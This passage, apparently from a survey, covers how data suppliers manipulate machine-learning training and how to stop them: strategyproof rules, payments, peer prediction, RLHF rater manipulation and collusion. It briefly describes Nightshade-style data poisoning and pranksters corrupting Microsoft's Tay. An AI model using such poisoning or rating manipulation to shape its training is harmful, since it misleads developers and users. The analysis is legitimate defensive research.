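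For a company, influencing retrieval therefore looks like a better investment than influencing training, because it works faster and the company can see the result. A brand preference planted through training may mostly vanish during instruction tuning, as it did in Graf and colleagues' larger models. Pages that a company writes for retrieval also stay on the web, so a developer may later collect them as training data, whether or not the company planned it.

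Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence training most when it produces a lot of text, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that has little other text and is used mostly in one country. A company can meet the first two conditions with press releases that many sites reprint word for word. It may not need the third, since a product that few outsiders write about gives it a similar advantage.

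### Suppliers who withdraw

Other suppliers want to keep their work out of training data. A publisher can put its articles behind a paywall, ask crawler operators not to collect them, or go to court, as the *New York Times* has done. It wants to protect its income and may not care what a model outputs about any particular subject. But withdrawing its articles changes the mix of the remaining data.

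Suppose the open web has 100 articles about a government, 80 from independent newspapers and 20 from the state. If the newspapers make 60 of theirs unavailable, the state's share rises from 20% to 50% without the state publishing anything new. The share shifts like this because the withdrawal isn't random. Waight and colleagues point out that independent newspapers in democracies are short of money and have to charge readers, while state-owned outlets don't face the same pressure and often leave their articles free.

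A single newspaper has little reason to consider this effect, because it bears the full cost of giving its work away, while withholding that work barely changes any model. If many newspapers reason this way, they can produce a model that none of them would have wanted.

Sometimes the law keeps text out of training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, explains that on some subjects Russian-language web text mostly reflects the state's view because Russia suppresses the alternatives. The paper describes filters that remove some of this text by topic. The filters reduce the state's influence on the model, but they can't recover what Russians would have written if they had been free to. They also give the developer more control over what the model learns about Russia.

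Artists can also leave their images online but alter them. Tools such as Glaze and Nightshade make changes that people barely notice but that are meant to disrupt a model's training. Glaze is supposed to stop a model from learning an artist's style, and Nightshade is supposed to make it learn wrong associations between words and pictures. Nightshade is a form of data poisoning, but its purpose is to make unauthorised copying expensive, and artists who use it would usually be content if developers left their pictures alone.

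### What private training sets hide

As long as developers keep their training sets private, outsiders can't measure how much of a supplier's text a commercial model has trained on. CulturaX shows what a developer could easily collect from the web, but a particular developer may have filtered out most of the state articles or trained on them several times. Memorised phrases prove that a model trained on some of the wording, but a model can also absorb a point of view from text it can't recite, so one that recites few such phrases may still have been influenced.

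Outsiders also can't see what the model would have said without the text. To find out, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the supplier's material and compare the answers. Waight and colleagues could approximate this only by adding text to a small open model, and they acknowledge that they don't know how closely that resembles commercial training.

Even comparing a model's answers across languages may not work for long. Developers could remove the differences by internally translating every question into English, or by training the model to give the same answer in every language. Waight and colleagues warn that this would hide the influence without removing it, and researchers would lose one of the few ways to detect it from outside.

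## Can a training rule make honesty the supplier's best choice?

Once a model has learned from an interested party's data, outsiders can rarely measure the effect. Some researchers therefore try to remove the motive for misreporting before training starts. They look for training rules that are strategyproof, meaning that no supplier can gain by reporting falsely, whatever the others report. Let M be the training rule, yᵢ the true data of supplier i, and r the reports of everyone else. The rule is strategyproof if, for every supplier, every r and every false report z,

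uᵢ(M(yᵢ, r)) ≥ uᵢ(M(z, r)),

where uᵢ measures how much supplier i likes the resulting model.

### Five managers and one forecast

A fashion chain plans to send the same number of coats to each of its five stores, and asks the store managers how many they want. They actually want 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. If the chain uses the mean of their answers and everyone reports honestly, each store gets 30 coats. But the fifth manager can get 50 by reporting 150, because (10 + 20 + 30 + 40 + 150) / 5 = 50.

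If the chain uses the median, honest reports again give a forecast of 30, but the forecast stays at 30 even if the fifth manager reports 150 or a million. She can change it only by reporting less than 30, which moves it away from what she wants. A report of 0, for example, lowers it to 20.

To prove this in general, let m be the median when a manager reports honestly, and suppose she wants more than m. Any report of m or more leaves the median at m. A report below m either leaves it there or lowers it, which takes it further from what she wants. The same argument, with the directions reversed, covers a manager who wants less than m, and a manager who wants exactly m already has it.

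The proof assumes that when two forecasts are both below or both above a manager's own figure, she prefers the nearer one. Economists call such preferences single-peaked.

The fourth and fifth managers can't raise the median by working together either. To lift it above 30, a manager who wants 30 or less would have to report more than 30, and would end up worse off. A rule that resists coalitions in this way is group strategyproof. Invented stores could still move the median, just as sham clinics could.

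When the forecast is the mean of the reports, every manager is tempted to exaggerate, not only the fifth. Wu, Zhu and colleagues proved in *The Battling Influencers Game* (2025) that when suppliers with different targets all try to steer an average, all but at most one exaggerate as far as they can in any equilibrium. If the chain accepts reports from 0 to 150, the first three managers report 0, the fourth reports 50 and the fifth reports 150, for a forecast of 40. With a limit of 60 the forecast would be 30, and with a limit of 250 it would be 50. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the limit, which has nothing to do with how many coats people want.

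### From one number to a regression

Dekel and colleagues asked whether the median's protection against lying extends to regression, where a model predicts different values for different inputs. In their simplest case, each supplier controls the label of one publicly known input and cares only about the model's error there. The candidate functions form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two candidates is also a candidate. They proved that empirical risk minimisation with the absolute loss is then group strategyproof, as long as the collector breaks ties by a suitable fixed rule.

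With the absolute loss, a label's influence on the fitted function doesn't depend on how far away it is, so exaggerating a label doesn't increase its influence. But with the squared loss, influence grows with distance. In Dekel and colleagues' example, two suppliers hold the labels 2 and 0, and the model must predict a single number. If both report honestly, the prediction is 1, but the first supplier can raise it to 2 by reporting 4. The same problem arises with any strictly convex loss whose slope grows without limit, unless the candidate functions are flexible enough to fit everyone's label perfectly.

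A loss that grows more slowly than distance can also reward lying. If the loss is the square root of the distance and the true labels are 1, 2, 4 and 6, the best single prediction is 2. The supplier with the label 6 can move the prediction closer to 6, from 2 to 4, by understating its label as 4, because two identical reports pull the prediction more strongly than two separate ones.

Suppliers usually hold more than one record, and then even the absolute loss can reward misreporting. Suppose one supplier's true labels are 1, 1 and 0, another's are 0, 0 and 1, and the model must again predict a single number. The six labels are evenly split, and the tie-breaking rule picks 0, which is wrong for two of the first supplier's three records. If that supplier reports its one 0 as a 1, the prediction becomes 1, which is wrong only for the record it misreported.

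Dekel and colleagues' remedy, project-and-fit, changes the labels in the same way this lie would. It replaces each supplier's labels with the predictions that fit that supplier's data best, then fits one model to all the replaced labels. When the model is a constant, or a line through the origin with one input, this method is group strategyproof and its average error is at most three times the smallest possible.

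Project-and-fit can make about three times as many errors as the best prediction. Suppose two clinics each hold 101 records, scored 0 or 1. One has 51 zeros and 50 ones, and the other has only ones. Predicting 1 for every record would be wrong 51 times. But project-and-fit counts the first clinic as 101 zeros, which produces a tie. If ties go to the smaller number, it predicts 0 and is wrong 151 times. No strategyproof rule without payments can guarantee a factor smaller than three, even with two suppliers.

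Project-and-fit fails for straight lines with both a slope and an intercept. Dekel and colleagues conjectured that for linear functions with two or more inputs, where each supplier holds at least three records, any strategyproof rule that can produce every function must be a dictatorship, which always fits one chosen supplier's data and ignores the rest. They also showed that a dictatorship's error can be any number of times larger than the best possible.

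All these results apply to the records in the training set. If suppliers care about a whole population of cases and the collector draws a random sample from it, the guarantees hold approximately. If the sample size is proportional to log(1/δ)/ε², no supplier gains more than ε by lying, with probability at least 1 − δ for each supplier's sample.

### Charging suppliers for their influence

Payments can restore strategyproofness for any loss function. The method, known as VCG after the economists Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, picks the model with the lowest total loss and charges each supplier for the others' loss under that model. It can then refund an amount that doesn't depend on the supplier's own report.

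Under the squared loss, the chain forecasts the mean of the five managers' reports. If the fifth manager is honest, the forecast is 30, her loss is 400 and the others' losses total 600. Without her, the forecast would have been 25 and the others' losses would have totalled 500, so the chain charges her the difference, 100. If she reports 150 instead, her loss falls to 0, but the others' losses rise to 3,000 and her charge rises to 2,500, so she pays 2,400 more to reduce her loss by 400.

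VCG isn't group strategyproof, because suppliers can lower each other's bills. If the fourth and fifth managers report 50 and 60 instead of 40 and 50, the forecast rises to 34. The fourth manager's combined loss and bill falls from 125 to 100, and the fifth's falls from 500 to 425.

Dekel and colleagues add that payments may be impractical, especially between websites and their users. VCG also requires money and prediction errors to be measured on the same scale, so a manager who would pay more than 2,400 for those extra 20 coats would still lie.

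### Other strategyproof rules

In *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions*, Chen, Podimata and colleagues (2018) looked for more rules that need no payments. They showed that when each supplier has one label, the absolute loss stays group strategyproof even if the collector gives suppliers different fixed weights or adds a convex penalty for complicated models, as engineers often do to avoid overfitting.

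Hervé Moulin had already shown that when the model predicts a single number, a strategyproof rule that treats all suppliers alike must take the median of their reports and some figures fixed in advance, called phantoms. Phantoms can even reproduce the forecast that results when suppliers exaggerate under the mean. When the limit was 150, the managers' lies produced a forecast of 40. The chain would get the same 40 from honest reports by adding the phantoms 30, 60, 90 and 120 and taking the median. This illustrates a general principle, used by Dekel and colleagues, that any result suppliers reach in equilibrium by lying can also come from a rule under which they tell the truth.

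Chen and colleagues extended the resistant line, an old statistical method, to regression with any number of inputs. In the basic method, the collector divides the points into a left and a right group and draws the line that has half of each group above it and half below. Their version uses more groups and replaces the line with a hyperplane, its equivalent in higher dimensions. It is group strategyproof if the groups meet certain geometric conditions.

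The conditions that make a rule strategyproof, meaning that no supplier can gain by lying, are easy to get wrong. Chen and colleagues found a mistake in an earlier proof by Perote and Perote-Peña, and gave examples in which supposedly strategyproof rules rewarded lying. They also proved that any strategyproof linear regression has, on some data, at least twice the squared error of ordinary least squares. A collector who wants a fit that is always close to least squares therefore has to accept that suppliers can manipulate it.

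The loss of accuracy can be larger in classification, where the answer is one of two labels. If each supplier controls one point, honesty is best because the only possible lie is to report the opposite label. The problem is harder when n suppliers label the same set of cases, may disagree, and the collector must choose from a fixed list of labelings. Balkanski and Zhu cite results by Reshef Meir and colleagues showing that, without using chance, even the best strategyproof rule has a worst-case error that grows in proportion to n. Meir and colleagues' own rule guarantees an error of at most 2n − 1 times the minimum, or 19 times with ten suppliers. A rule that uses chance can reduce the factor to three on average.

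### Using outside advice

A fashion chain can make its own rough estimate of demand instead of relying only on its managers. Balkanski and Zhu add such an estimate to project-and-fit as extra copies of a fixed label. The copies work like phantoms, so the rule is still strategyproof. A number γ between 0 and 2 sets how much the collector trusts the estimate, with smaller values meaning more trust. For a model that predicts a single number, the table gives the worst-case error as a multiple of the minimum error.

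| γ | Copies of the estimate, per supplied record | Error if the estimate is right | Error if the estimate is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 9 |

With five managers and a γ of 0.5, the rule adds three copies of the chain's estimate to the five reports. If the estimate is 25, the forecast becomes 25. Balkanski and Zhu proved that no deterministic strategyproof rule offers a better trade-off in general, so a collector can't benefit from a good estimate without risking more from a bad one.

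The trade-off is much worse in classification with three or more possible labelings. Any deterministic rule that does better than Meir's when the advice is right can do arbitrarily badly when the advice is wrong. A collector would probably be better off ignoring the advice unless there is good reason to trust it.

### Models for each user

A recommendation service might train a personal model for each user and a global model for everyone. To help users who have supplied little data, it can penalise differences between each personal model and the global one. If the penalty is the squared distance between the two, a single user can move the global model almost anywhere.

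*Strategyproof Learning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) replaced this penalty in a system called Licchavi. The new penalty resembles the squared distance near zero and the absolute distance further out, which limits how hard each user can pull the global model in any one direction. Users who have supplied little data pull less. The paper calls the principle "one person, one unit of force".

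Licchavi is strategyproof if each user's loss splits into separate parts, one for each of the model's parameters, but not in general. Otherwise, it is approximately strategyproof when there are enough users. An honest user's distance from the model they want is then at most 1 + α times the smallest distance they could reach by lying, where α depends on how users' preferences vary.

Farhadkhani and colleagues contrast strategyproof learning with learning that tolerates a minority of malicious users, which often works by discarding outliers. In a political dispute, the outliers may be a minority with unusual but sincere views. And if most users are strategic, there is no honest majority to compare outliers with. A strategyproof rule keeps everyone's data and doesn't need most users to be selfless.

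The principle of "one person, one unit of force" offers little protection if one person can open a thousand accounts. The paper cites a report that Facebook removed 15 billion fake accounts in two years. It therefore argues that learning systems should accept only data signed by a known user.

### Choosing between more than two options

The median works because coat forecasts lie on a line and each manager has a favourite point on it. Many choices lack this structure. A person might rank three possible chatbot answers in any order, and none of them is naturally in the middle.

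Suppose voters may rank three or more options in any order, and any of the options can win. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that the only strategyproof voting rule that doesn't involve chance, meaning one under which nobody ever gains by misreporting, is then a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins. With only two options, a majority vote is strategyproof, since voting for the option you like less can't help you.

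Ratings of AI answers show how the manipulation works. Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites a finding by Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues that when raters differ in ways the reward model has no data on, it in effect ranks answers by Borda count, which gives an answer one point for every comparison it wins.

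Suppose five raters rank three answers. Three prefer A to B and B to C, and two prefer B to A and A to C. A wins with 8 points, against 7 for B and 0 for C. But the two raters who like B best can make it win by falsely ranking C, which everyone thinks is the worst answer, above A. A then falls to 6 points, and B wins with 7.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests rules that are harder to manipulate, such as those that always pick an answer that beats every other by majority. Such a rule would defeat this lie, since A still beats both B and C by three votes to two. But it isn't a dictatorship, so Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem guarantees that some other set of raters could manipulate it.

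### Learning from demonstrations

People can also show an AI system what they want by doing the task themselves. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that watches several people and then acts to benefit them all. It applies a later theorem of Gibbard's, which covers rules that use chance, to show that if no demonstrator can ever gain by misleading the robot, the robot must in effect pick at random among rules that let one person choose and rules that allow only two outcomes.

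They also found that manipulation is easy to compute for a common kind of learner, one that matches the average features of all the demonstrations, such as how often people visited each place. A strategic demonstrator multiplies the average she wants by the number of people, subtracts the others' total, and gives a demonstration as close to the result as she can. The fifth manager does the same calculation to get her report of 5 × 50 − 100 = 150.

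Fickinger and colleagues give Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a real example. Tay learned from Twitter users, and in 2016 pranksters took less than a day to make it post racist comments by sending it many extreme messages. Users knew that Tay was learning from them, and they could send it messages for free.

The proposed remedy is to collect demonstrations that matter to the people who give them. If someone misleads a navigation system by driving to work along a route she dislikes, she has a bad journey herself. Let β be how much she cares about the demonstration compared with what the system does later. If rewards are whole numbers no larger than M, she never benefits from dishonesty when β is greater than M, because any lie that could help her later loses her at least β during the demonstration and gains her at most M afterwards.

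Even a β too small to guarantee honesty can reduce manipulation. In a vote with three voters and three options, the share of possible preferences open to manipulation falls from a third when β is 0 to a ninth when β is 1. This helps much less with paid raters, whose β is close to zero because most of them will probably never have to use the answers they pick.

### What honest feedback costs

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) measured this problem for RLHF in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In their example, one rater cares only about detail and another only about politeness. They compare two answers, one that scores ½ for both detail and politeness, and one that scores ¾ for detail and 0 for politeness. If both raters are honest, a system that adds up their preferences picks the balanced answer, which is worth 1 in total. But if the rater who likes detail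 also pretends to dislike politeness, the two views on politeness cancel out and the system picks the detailed answer. The total value falls to ¾, all of which goes to the rater who lied.

In the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the trained system almost worthless to the group by claiming a strong preference about a feature that nobody, including her, cares about.

A fully strategyproof method isn't much better. Kleine Buening and colleagues used Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem to prove that with k raters, any such method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best achievable average satisfaction. More data doesn't help, because the method must either follow one rater's preferences or choose between two fixed options. This is a worst case, in which the other raters may want nearly the opposite of what the favoured rater wants. Raters who mostly agree would lose much less.

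One compromise is to fit a separate reward model for each rater, take the median of each weight across the raters, and choose a policy cautiously, in case the estimates are wrong. With d features and n comparisons per rater, a rater's gain from lying is at most roughly proportional to √(d/n), so quadrupling the comparisons halves the bound. The bound also depends on how well the comparisons cover everything the system might do, not only the best behaviour, because a lying rater could push the system towards any behaviour.

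The system's shortfall from the best achievable result is roughly of order √(d/k) + k√(d/n). More raters reduce the first term but increase the second. To keep the second term constant when the number of raters doubles, each rater must make four times as many comparisons, so the total rises eightfold. The guarantee also assumes that the system can combine features in any proportions. That seems optimistic for a chatbot, since a very detailed answer usually can't also be very short.

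*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) gives a more optimistic result for ordinary RLHF. In its model, raters can manipulate training by changing how strongly they appear to prefer one answer, for example by picking it 95% of the time instead of 60%. If they can change only which answer they favour, RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule that works like a separate vote on each issue. RLHF is also close to this rule when raters are decisive on every question the model will meet in use. The result must depend on narrower assumptions about what raters want than the Borda example does, because in that example two raters gained just by switching sides between A and C.

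Another option is to charge raters for their influence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes versions of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism for fine-tuning a language model on several parties' reward models. These might work better for companies that share a model than for people paid by the hour to rate answers.

### Sharing data with a biased learner

A strategyproof rule works only if the collector sticks to it. The fifth manager can safely say 50 because the chain has promised to use the median and won't exploit what she tells it. Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues (2026) studied a learner that makes no such promise in *Learning with Conflicts of Interest*. A user decides what data to share with a service whose interests differ from hers, such as a shopping site that favours its own products. The service knows that she may be selective or untruthful,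 and interprets her data however suits it best.

In the simplest version, the service's ideal model is a number w. Only the user's data reveals w, and the service initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The user wants w + b, where b is the conflict between them. If she reports only whether w is above or below a threshold t, the service picks the middle of the range, which is t/2 for a low report and (1 + t)/2 for a high one. The threshold is stable if a user exactly at t likes both results equally, so

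t + b = ½ · (t/2 + (1 + t)/2), which gives t = ½ − 2b.

The threshold t is above zero only if b is less than ¼. If b is 0.1, t is 0.3, and the service picks 0.15 or 0.65. Aryal and colleagues proved that when b is ¼ or more, nothing the user reports can influence the service, because she would always claim a high value and the service would disregard the claim.

Communication can still work under a larger conflict if the model has several parameters. In one example from Aryal and colleagues, a loan model gives weights to income and credit score, and the user wants both weights to be higher than the service does. They disagree about how generous the model should be, but not about which factor matters more, so the service can still believe the user about that. Aryal and colleagues proved that the user can have some influence however large the conflict is, if the service's initial beliefs are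 spread equally in every direction around their average.

### The implant maker

The implant maker is a hard test for all these rules, because it wants to sell implants and doesn't care whether the model is accurate. Suppose it knows from its records that 10% of its implants fail, and four clinics report rates of 8%, 9%, 11% and 12%. If the maker reports 10%, the median and the mean of the five reports are both 10%. If it reports 0%, the median falls to 9% and the mean to 8%. The maker therefore gains less by lying when the rule uses the median, but it still gains.

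This doesn't contradict the proof about the median, which assumes that suppliers want forecasts close to the figure they hold. The maker holds a figure of 10% but wants a forecast of 0%. A strategyproof rule in effect gets people to say truthfully what they want the model to output. When a search company asks raters which page they prefer for "Jaguar", their preferences may be just what it wants to learn. But the hospital group wants to know how often implants fail, and learning which forecast the maker prefers doesn't tell it that.

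Wu and colleagues also studied suppliers who, like the maker, want to push a prediction as far as possible in one direction instead of towards a target. Under the mean, such a supplier does best by exaggerating as much as possible no matter what the other suppliers do, so it doesn't need to know what they want.

Applying the absolute loss to individual patient records would remove the maker's influence, but surgeons would learn nothing from the result. Minimizing the absolute loss gives the median, and since most implants don't fail, the median record is a success whether or not the maker lies.

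The regression results also assume that the collector knows which cases each supplier holds, so that a supplier can only change their labels. The maker's easiest way to cheat is to leave out failures. A hospital group that knows how many implants it has fitted can treat missing records as failures, but without that number, these guarantees don't cover a maker that withholds records.

VCG payments would make lying more expensive, but the maker could still gain from it if the profit from extra sales exceeded its bill. The bill covers only the losses of other suppliers. Patients who receive the implant later haven't supplied data, so their losses wouldn't count unless somebody reported on their behalf.

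Fickinger and colleagues' idea of giving suppliers a stake in what they show seems more promising. Suppose the maker must pay for every repeat operation beyond the failure rate it reported. If it reports 1% when the real rate is 10%, it pays for about 90 extra operations per 1,000 patients. This gives it a reason to report honestly if those operations cost more than it earns from the extra sales, and if someone else counts the failures.

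## Can payment buy honest data when the answer cannot be checked?

A collector can pay suppliers for accuracy if somebody later learns what happened, such as when a hospital counts the repeat operations on an implant. Otherwise, the collector can only compare suppliers' reports with each other. Most strategyproof training rules don't use payments, but here the payment has to make lying less profitable than reporting honestly.

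### When the outcome becomes known

Suppose a clinic believes an implant has a 70% chance of lasting ten years. A hospital group asks the clinic for a probability and promises to pay once it knows the outcome. If it pays $10 times the probability the clinic gave to the actual outcome, an honest report earns $5.80 on average (0.7 × $7 + 0.3 × $3). A claim of 100% earns $7 on average, so this payment rewards exaggeration.

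The quadratic score removes the temptation. It pays $10 × (1 − (o − q)²), where q is the reported probability and o is 1 if the implant lasts and 0 if it fails. A clinic that says 70% gets $9.10 or $5.10, which averages $7.90. Saying 100% now averages $7, and saying 50% pays $7.50 whatever happens. For a supplier whose real belief is p,

expected score = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it disappears when q = p. A strictly proper scoring rule is a payment rule under which the true belief is the single best report. Another example is the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability the report gave to what happened. Multiplying a proper score by a positive number, or adding a constant, leaves it proper.

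A proper score rewards honesty on a single question, but a collector often uses early answers to choose later questions. Echenique and Prasad (2019), in *Incentive Compatible Active Learning*, show how a paid respondent can exploit this. Suppose an experimenter offers Bob a coin toss for $1 or a sure 10 cents, and raises the sure amount 10 cents at a time until he takes it. She then picks one of the questions she asked at random and pays him according to his choice. Bob values the toss at 50 cents. If he honestly accepts 60 cents, he can expect about 52 cents, but if he holds out for a dollar, he can expect 55. Echenique and Prasad make honesty his best choice in this case with a payment that depends only on his final decision.

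### Two raters and no answer key

Peer prediction means paying a supplier according to how its report relates to other suppliers' reports. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser developed it in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004) for product reviews, where there may be no objective answer to check a review against.

In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one pleases 85% of raters and a bad one pleases 45%, so a rater who knows nothing else expects 65% of people to be pleased. A rater who was pleased should raise that to 71%, and one who was displeased should lower it to 54%. Even the displeased rater thinks the next person was probably pleased, so she would hide her bad experience if the collector simply paid raters for agreeing.

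Instead, the collector turns her report into a forecast of the other rater's report, either 71% or 54%, and scores the forecast. With the quadratic score and a $10 scale (Miller and colleagues used the logarithmic score), she gets these payments:

| Her report | Other rater says "pleased" | Other rater says "displeased" |
|---|---|---|
| Pleased | $9.17 | $4.94 |
| Displeased | $7.84 | $7.13 |

If the other rater is honest, a displeased rater can expect to earn $7.51 for telling the truth and $7.20 for lying, while a pleased rater can expect $7.95 and $7.64. Honesty is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither rater can gain by lying while the other stays honest.

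The incentive to try the product at all is weaker. A rater who skips it and says "pleased" expects $7.69, only 11 cents less than an honest rater earns on average. If trying the product takes effort she values at $1, the collector has to multiply the payments by more than nine. It can then subtract a constant from every payment, but if no payment may be negative, it still pays about $26 on average for $1 of effort. Miller and colleagues suggest collecting a deposit from raters, which makes negative payments possible.

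The scheme has other equilibria besides honest reporting. If both raters say "pleased" whatever they experienced, their reports tell the collector nothing, yet each rater gets $9.17, more than the $7.80 that honest raters average, and neither gains by switching. Always saying "displeased" is also an equilibrium, though it pays only $7.13.

The collector must also know how common each kind of product is and how raters react to it. Miller and colleagues propose estimating both from past ratings. The scheme can still fail if a rater knows something relevant that her report leaves out. For instance, an economist on a funding panel may like a proposal but suspect that the computer scientist she is scored against will hate it.

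### Surprisingly common answers

Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, works without the collector knowing those probabilities, although respondents still have to share the same starting beliefs. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer then scores

ln(actual share of people who gave it / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. A separate score rewards accurate predictions.

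If the same product has a large number of raters and is bad, 45% of them are pleased. The average prediction is that about 61% will be, because the pleased raters predict 71% and the others 54%. "Pleased" is less common than predicted, so it scores −0.30, while "displeased" scores +0.38. A displeased rater can't be sure that the product is bad, but her own experience makes it more likely, so she expects her true answer to be surprisingly common.

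*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested the method by asking people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items didn't exist. The paper reports that the scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to know the invented items, and that paying people by their scores made them more truthful. The respondents had no stake in the results beyond their pay.

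The truth serum also lowers the reward for identical answers. If everybody says "pleased" and predicts that everybody will, the answer is no more common than expected and scores zero, while honest answers average about 0.08. The collector has to give the prediction score less weight than the answer score, because with equal weights the payments always add up to zero, even when everyone answers honestly.

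Later mechanisms get a similar result by using several tasks. In a simple version of an idea from Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh, two raters earn a point if their reports on the same product agree, and lose a point if their reports on two different products agree. Raters who always say "pleased" earn 1 − 1 = 0. Honest raters agree 62.5% of the time about the same product and 54.5% of the time about different ones, so they average 0.08 points. The collector doesn't need to know these percentages, but it does need raters who judge several products and treat them all alike.

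### Paying for whole data sets

Training data usually arrives as measurements or files of records, and good ones cost money to produce. Cai, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2014), in *Optimum Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources*, studied workers who each estimate one value of an unknown function. More effort makes a worker's estimate less noisy, but the buyer never sees the effort or the true value. It pays worker i

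pᵢ = cᵢ − dᵢ · (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²,

where yᵢ is the worker's estimate and ŷᵢ is the prediction of a model trained on everyone else's data.

Suppose a worker who spends $e on effort gets an estimate with variance 1/e, as if each dollar bought one more measurement. The noise in her estimate lowers her pay by d/e on average, and the effort costs her e, so she does best by choosing e = √d. A buyer who wants $4 of effort sets d at 16. If the model trained on the other workers' data has a mean squared error of 0.05, setting c at 8.80 makes her expected payment $4. The other workers' errors lower her pay but don't change her best choice of effort, so she doesn't need to guess how hard they will work.

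The buyer pays workers only enough to compensate them for their effort, and no buyer could do better. But the buyer must know exactly how each worker's effort affects her accuracy. In this example, even a worker who does everything right would owe the buyer money about 18% of the time if errors are normally distributed. The workers also choose only how hard to work; they don't care what the model predicts, and they don't invent estimates.

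Chen, Shen and Zheng (2020), in *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction*, let suppliers alter their data. They extend the logarithmic version of peer prediction to whole data sets, scoring each supplier by how much its data and the others' data support the same conclusions. For two data sets D₁ and D₂ and a list of hypotheses θ, the score is the logarithm of

Σ P(θ | D₁) · P(θ | D₂) / P(θ), summed over every θ.

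Suppose an implant's failure rate is either 1% or 10%, and the two are equally likely at the start. A clinic's true records and the other clinics' records each make the 10% rate 90% likely. The sum is then (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5 = 1.64. If the clinic hides enough failures to make the 10% rate look only 10% likely, the sum drops to 0.36. A supplier can't raise its expected score by altering its data when the others are honest.

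The buyer needs no test set, but it needs agreed starting probabilities, a correct statistical model and proof of each supplier's identity. The suppliers' data sets must also be independent of one another once θ is known. Even then, the rule may miss some lies. For example, when the buyer estimates the average of normally distributed data with a known variance, the rule detects copied or withheld records but may miss altered values.

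A buyer who does have reliable test data can measure a record's usefulness directly. In *Rewarding High-Quality Data via Influence for Linear Regression*, Richardson, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings (2019) propose paying for a record's influence, which is the model's test error without the record minus its test error with it. The buyer must also know an upper limit on what a record costs to produce. Honest reporting is an equilibrium because a supplier who knows only its own observation can't expect to improve the model by reporting something else.

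A better-informed supplier may earn more by lying. Suppose a model predicts the average of four records, which is 12 years, while the average in the test set is 10. An honest fifth record of 10 years moves the prediction to 11.6 and cuts the squared error by 1.44. A false record of 2 years moves it to 10 and cuts the squared error by 4. If payment is proportional to the cut in error, the lie earns almost three times as much. Chen, Shen and Zheng warn that a biased test set can also encourage suppliers to bias their data in the same direction.

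Influence also falls quickly as data accumulates. By Richardson and colleagues' approximation, a record that arrives after 900 others earns about a thousandth as much as the first if the buyer starts the model with 100 random points. This encourages people to report early, but later suppliers may not earn enough to cover their costs.

### When the model is worth more than the payment

All these guarantees assume that suppliers care about their pay and perhaps their effort. An interested party also gains from changing the model. It will be honest only if, for every false report z it could make,

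expected payment for honesty − expected payment for z ≥ gain from the model that z produces.

Miller and colleagues address such conflicts of interest by scaling up the payments. In their example, a displeased rater loses 31 cents by saying "pleased". If a vendor offers her $100 to say it, the collector must multiply every payment by more than 320. The gap between the best and worst payments grows from $4.23 to about $1,370. This may be affordable for a few important reviews, but the collector has to know how large the bribe might be.

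The implant maker has much more to gain. Suppose it would earn an extra $5 million if the model learned a 1% failure rate instead of 10%. The hospital group has $1 million to pay ten suppliers. Under the rule of Chen, Shen and Zheng, each supplier must receive between zero and an equal share of the budget, so the maker risks at most $100,000 by lying. No score could satisfy the inequality unless the budget were at least $50 million.

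The quadratic score requires still more money, even if the hospital group later observes what happens to patients. On a scale of A dollars, reporting 1% instead of 10% costs the maker A × 0.09², or 0.0081A. To outweigh $5 million, A must be at least $617 million. That deters only the 1% report. If the maker's profit rises in proportion to how far it understates the rate, its most profitable report is 5.5%, which earns it $1.25 million more than reporting 10% would.

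Small lies are hard to deter because the penalty grows with the square of the lie, while the profit grows in proportion to it. The hospital group would need a scale of about $5.6 billion to keep the maker's most profitable lie within half a percentage point. Charging the maker for excess repeat operations avoids this problem, because that charge also rises in proportion to the lie.

### Collusion and shared chatbots

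Suppliers can also agree on what to report. Under the one-time rule of Chen, Shen and Zheng, clinics get the highest possible score if they all submit files that point with certainty to the same failure rate, even if the files are invented. Their rule for repeated purchases also compares each file with the next day's data from other suppliers, so submitting the same extreme file every day earns no bonus. But this rule assumes that the quantity of interest changes independently from day to day, which might be true for some daily demand forecasts but not for an implant with a constant failure rate.

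Because payments are never negative, someone with no data can also submit a fake file and expect to be paid. Chen, Shen and Zheng acknowledge this and add that fake accounts make the problem worse. Miller and colleagues suggest choosing each rater's partner at random after the reports are in, and making raters fund one another's payments so that they can't all profit together. Neither measure helps much against a maker that secretly runs most of the clinics and cares more about sales than the payments.

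Paid annotators who use the same chatbot can give matching answers without communicating. *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) notes that workers on data collection platforms use language models to finish tasks faster, citing two 2023 papers by Veniamin Veselovsky and others. This is a problem for peer prediction, which cannot distinguish reports that agree because they are true from reports that agree because the same chatbot wrote them.

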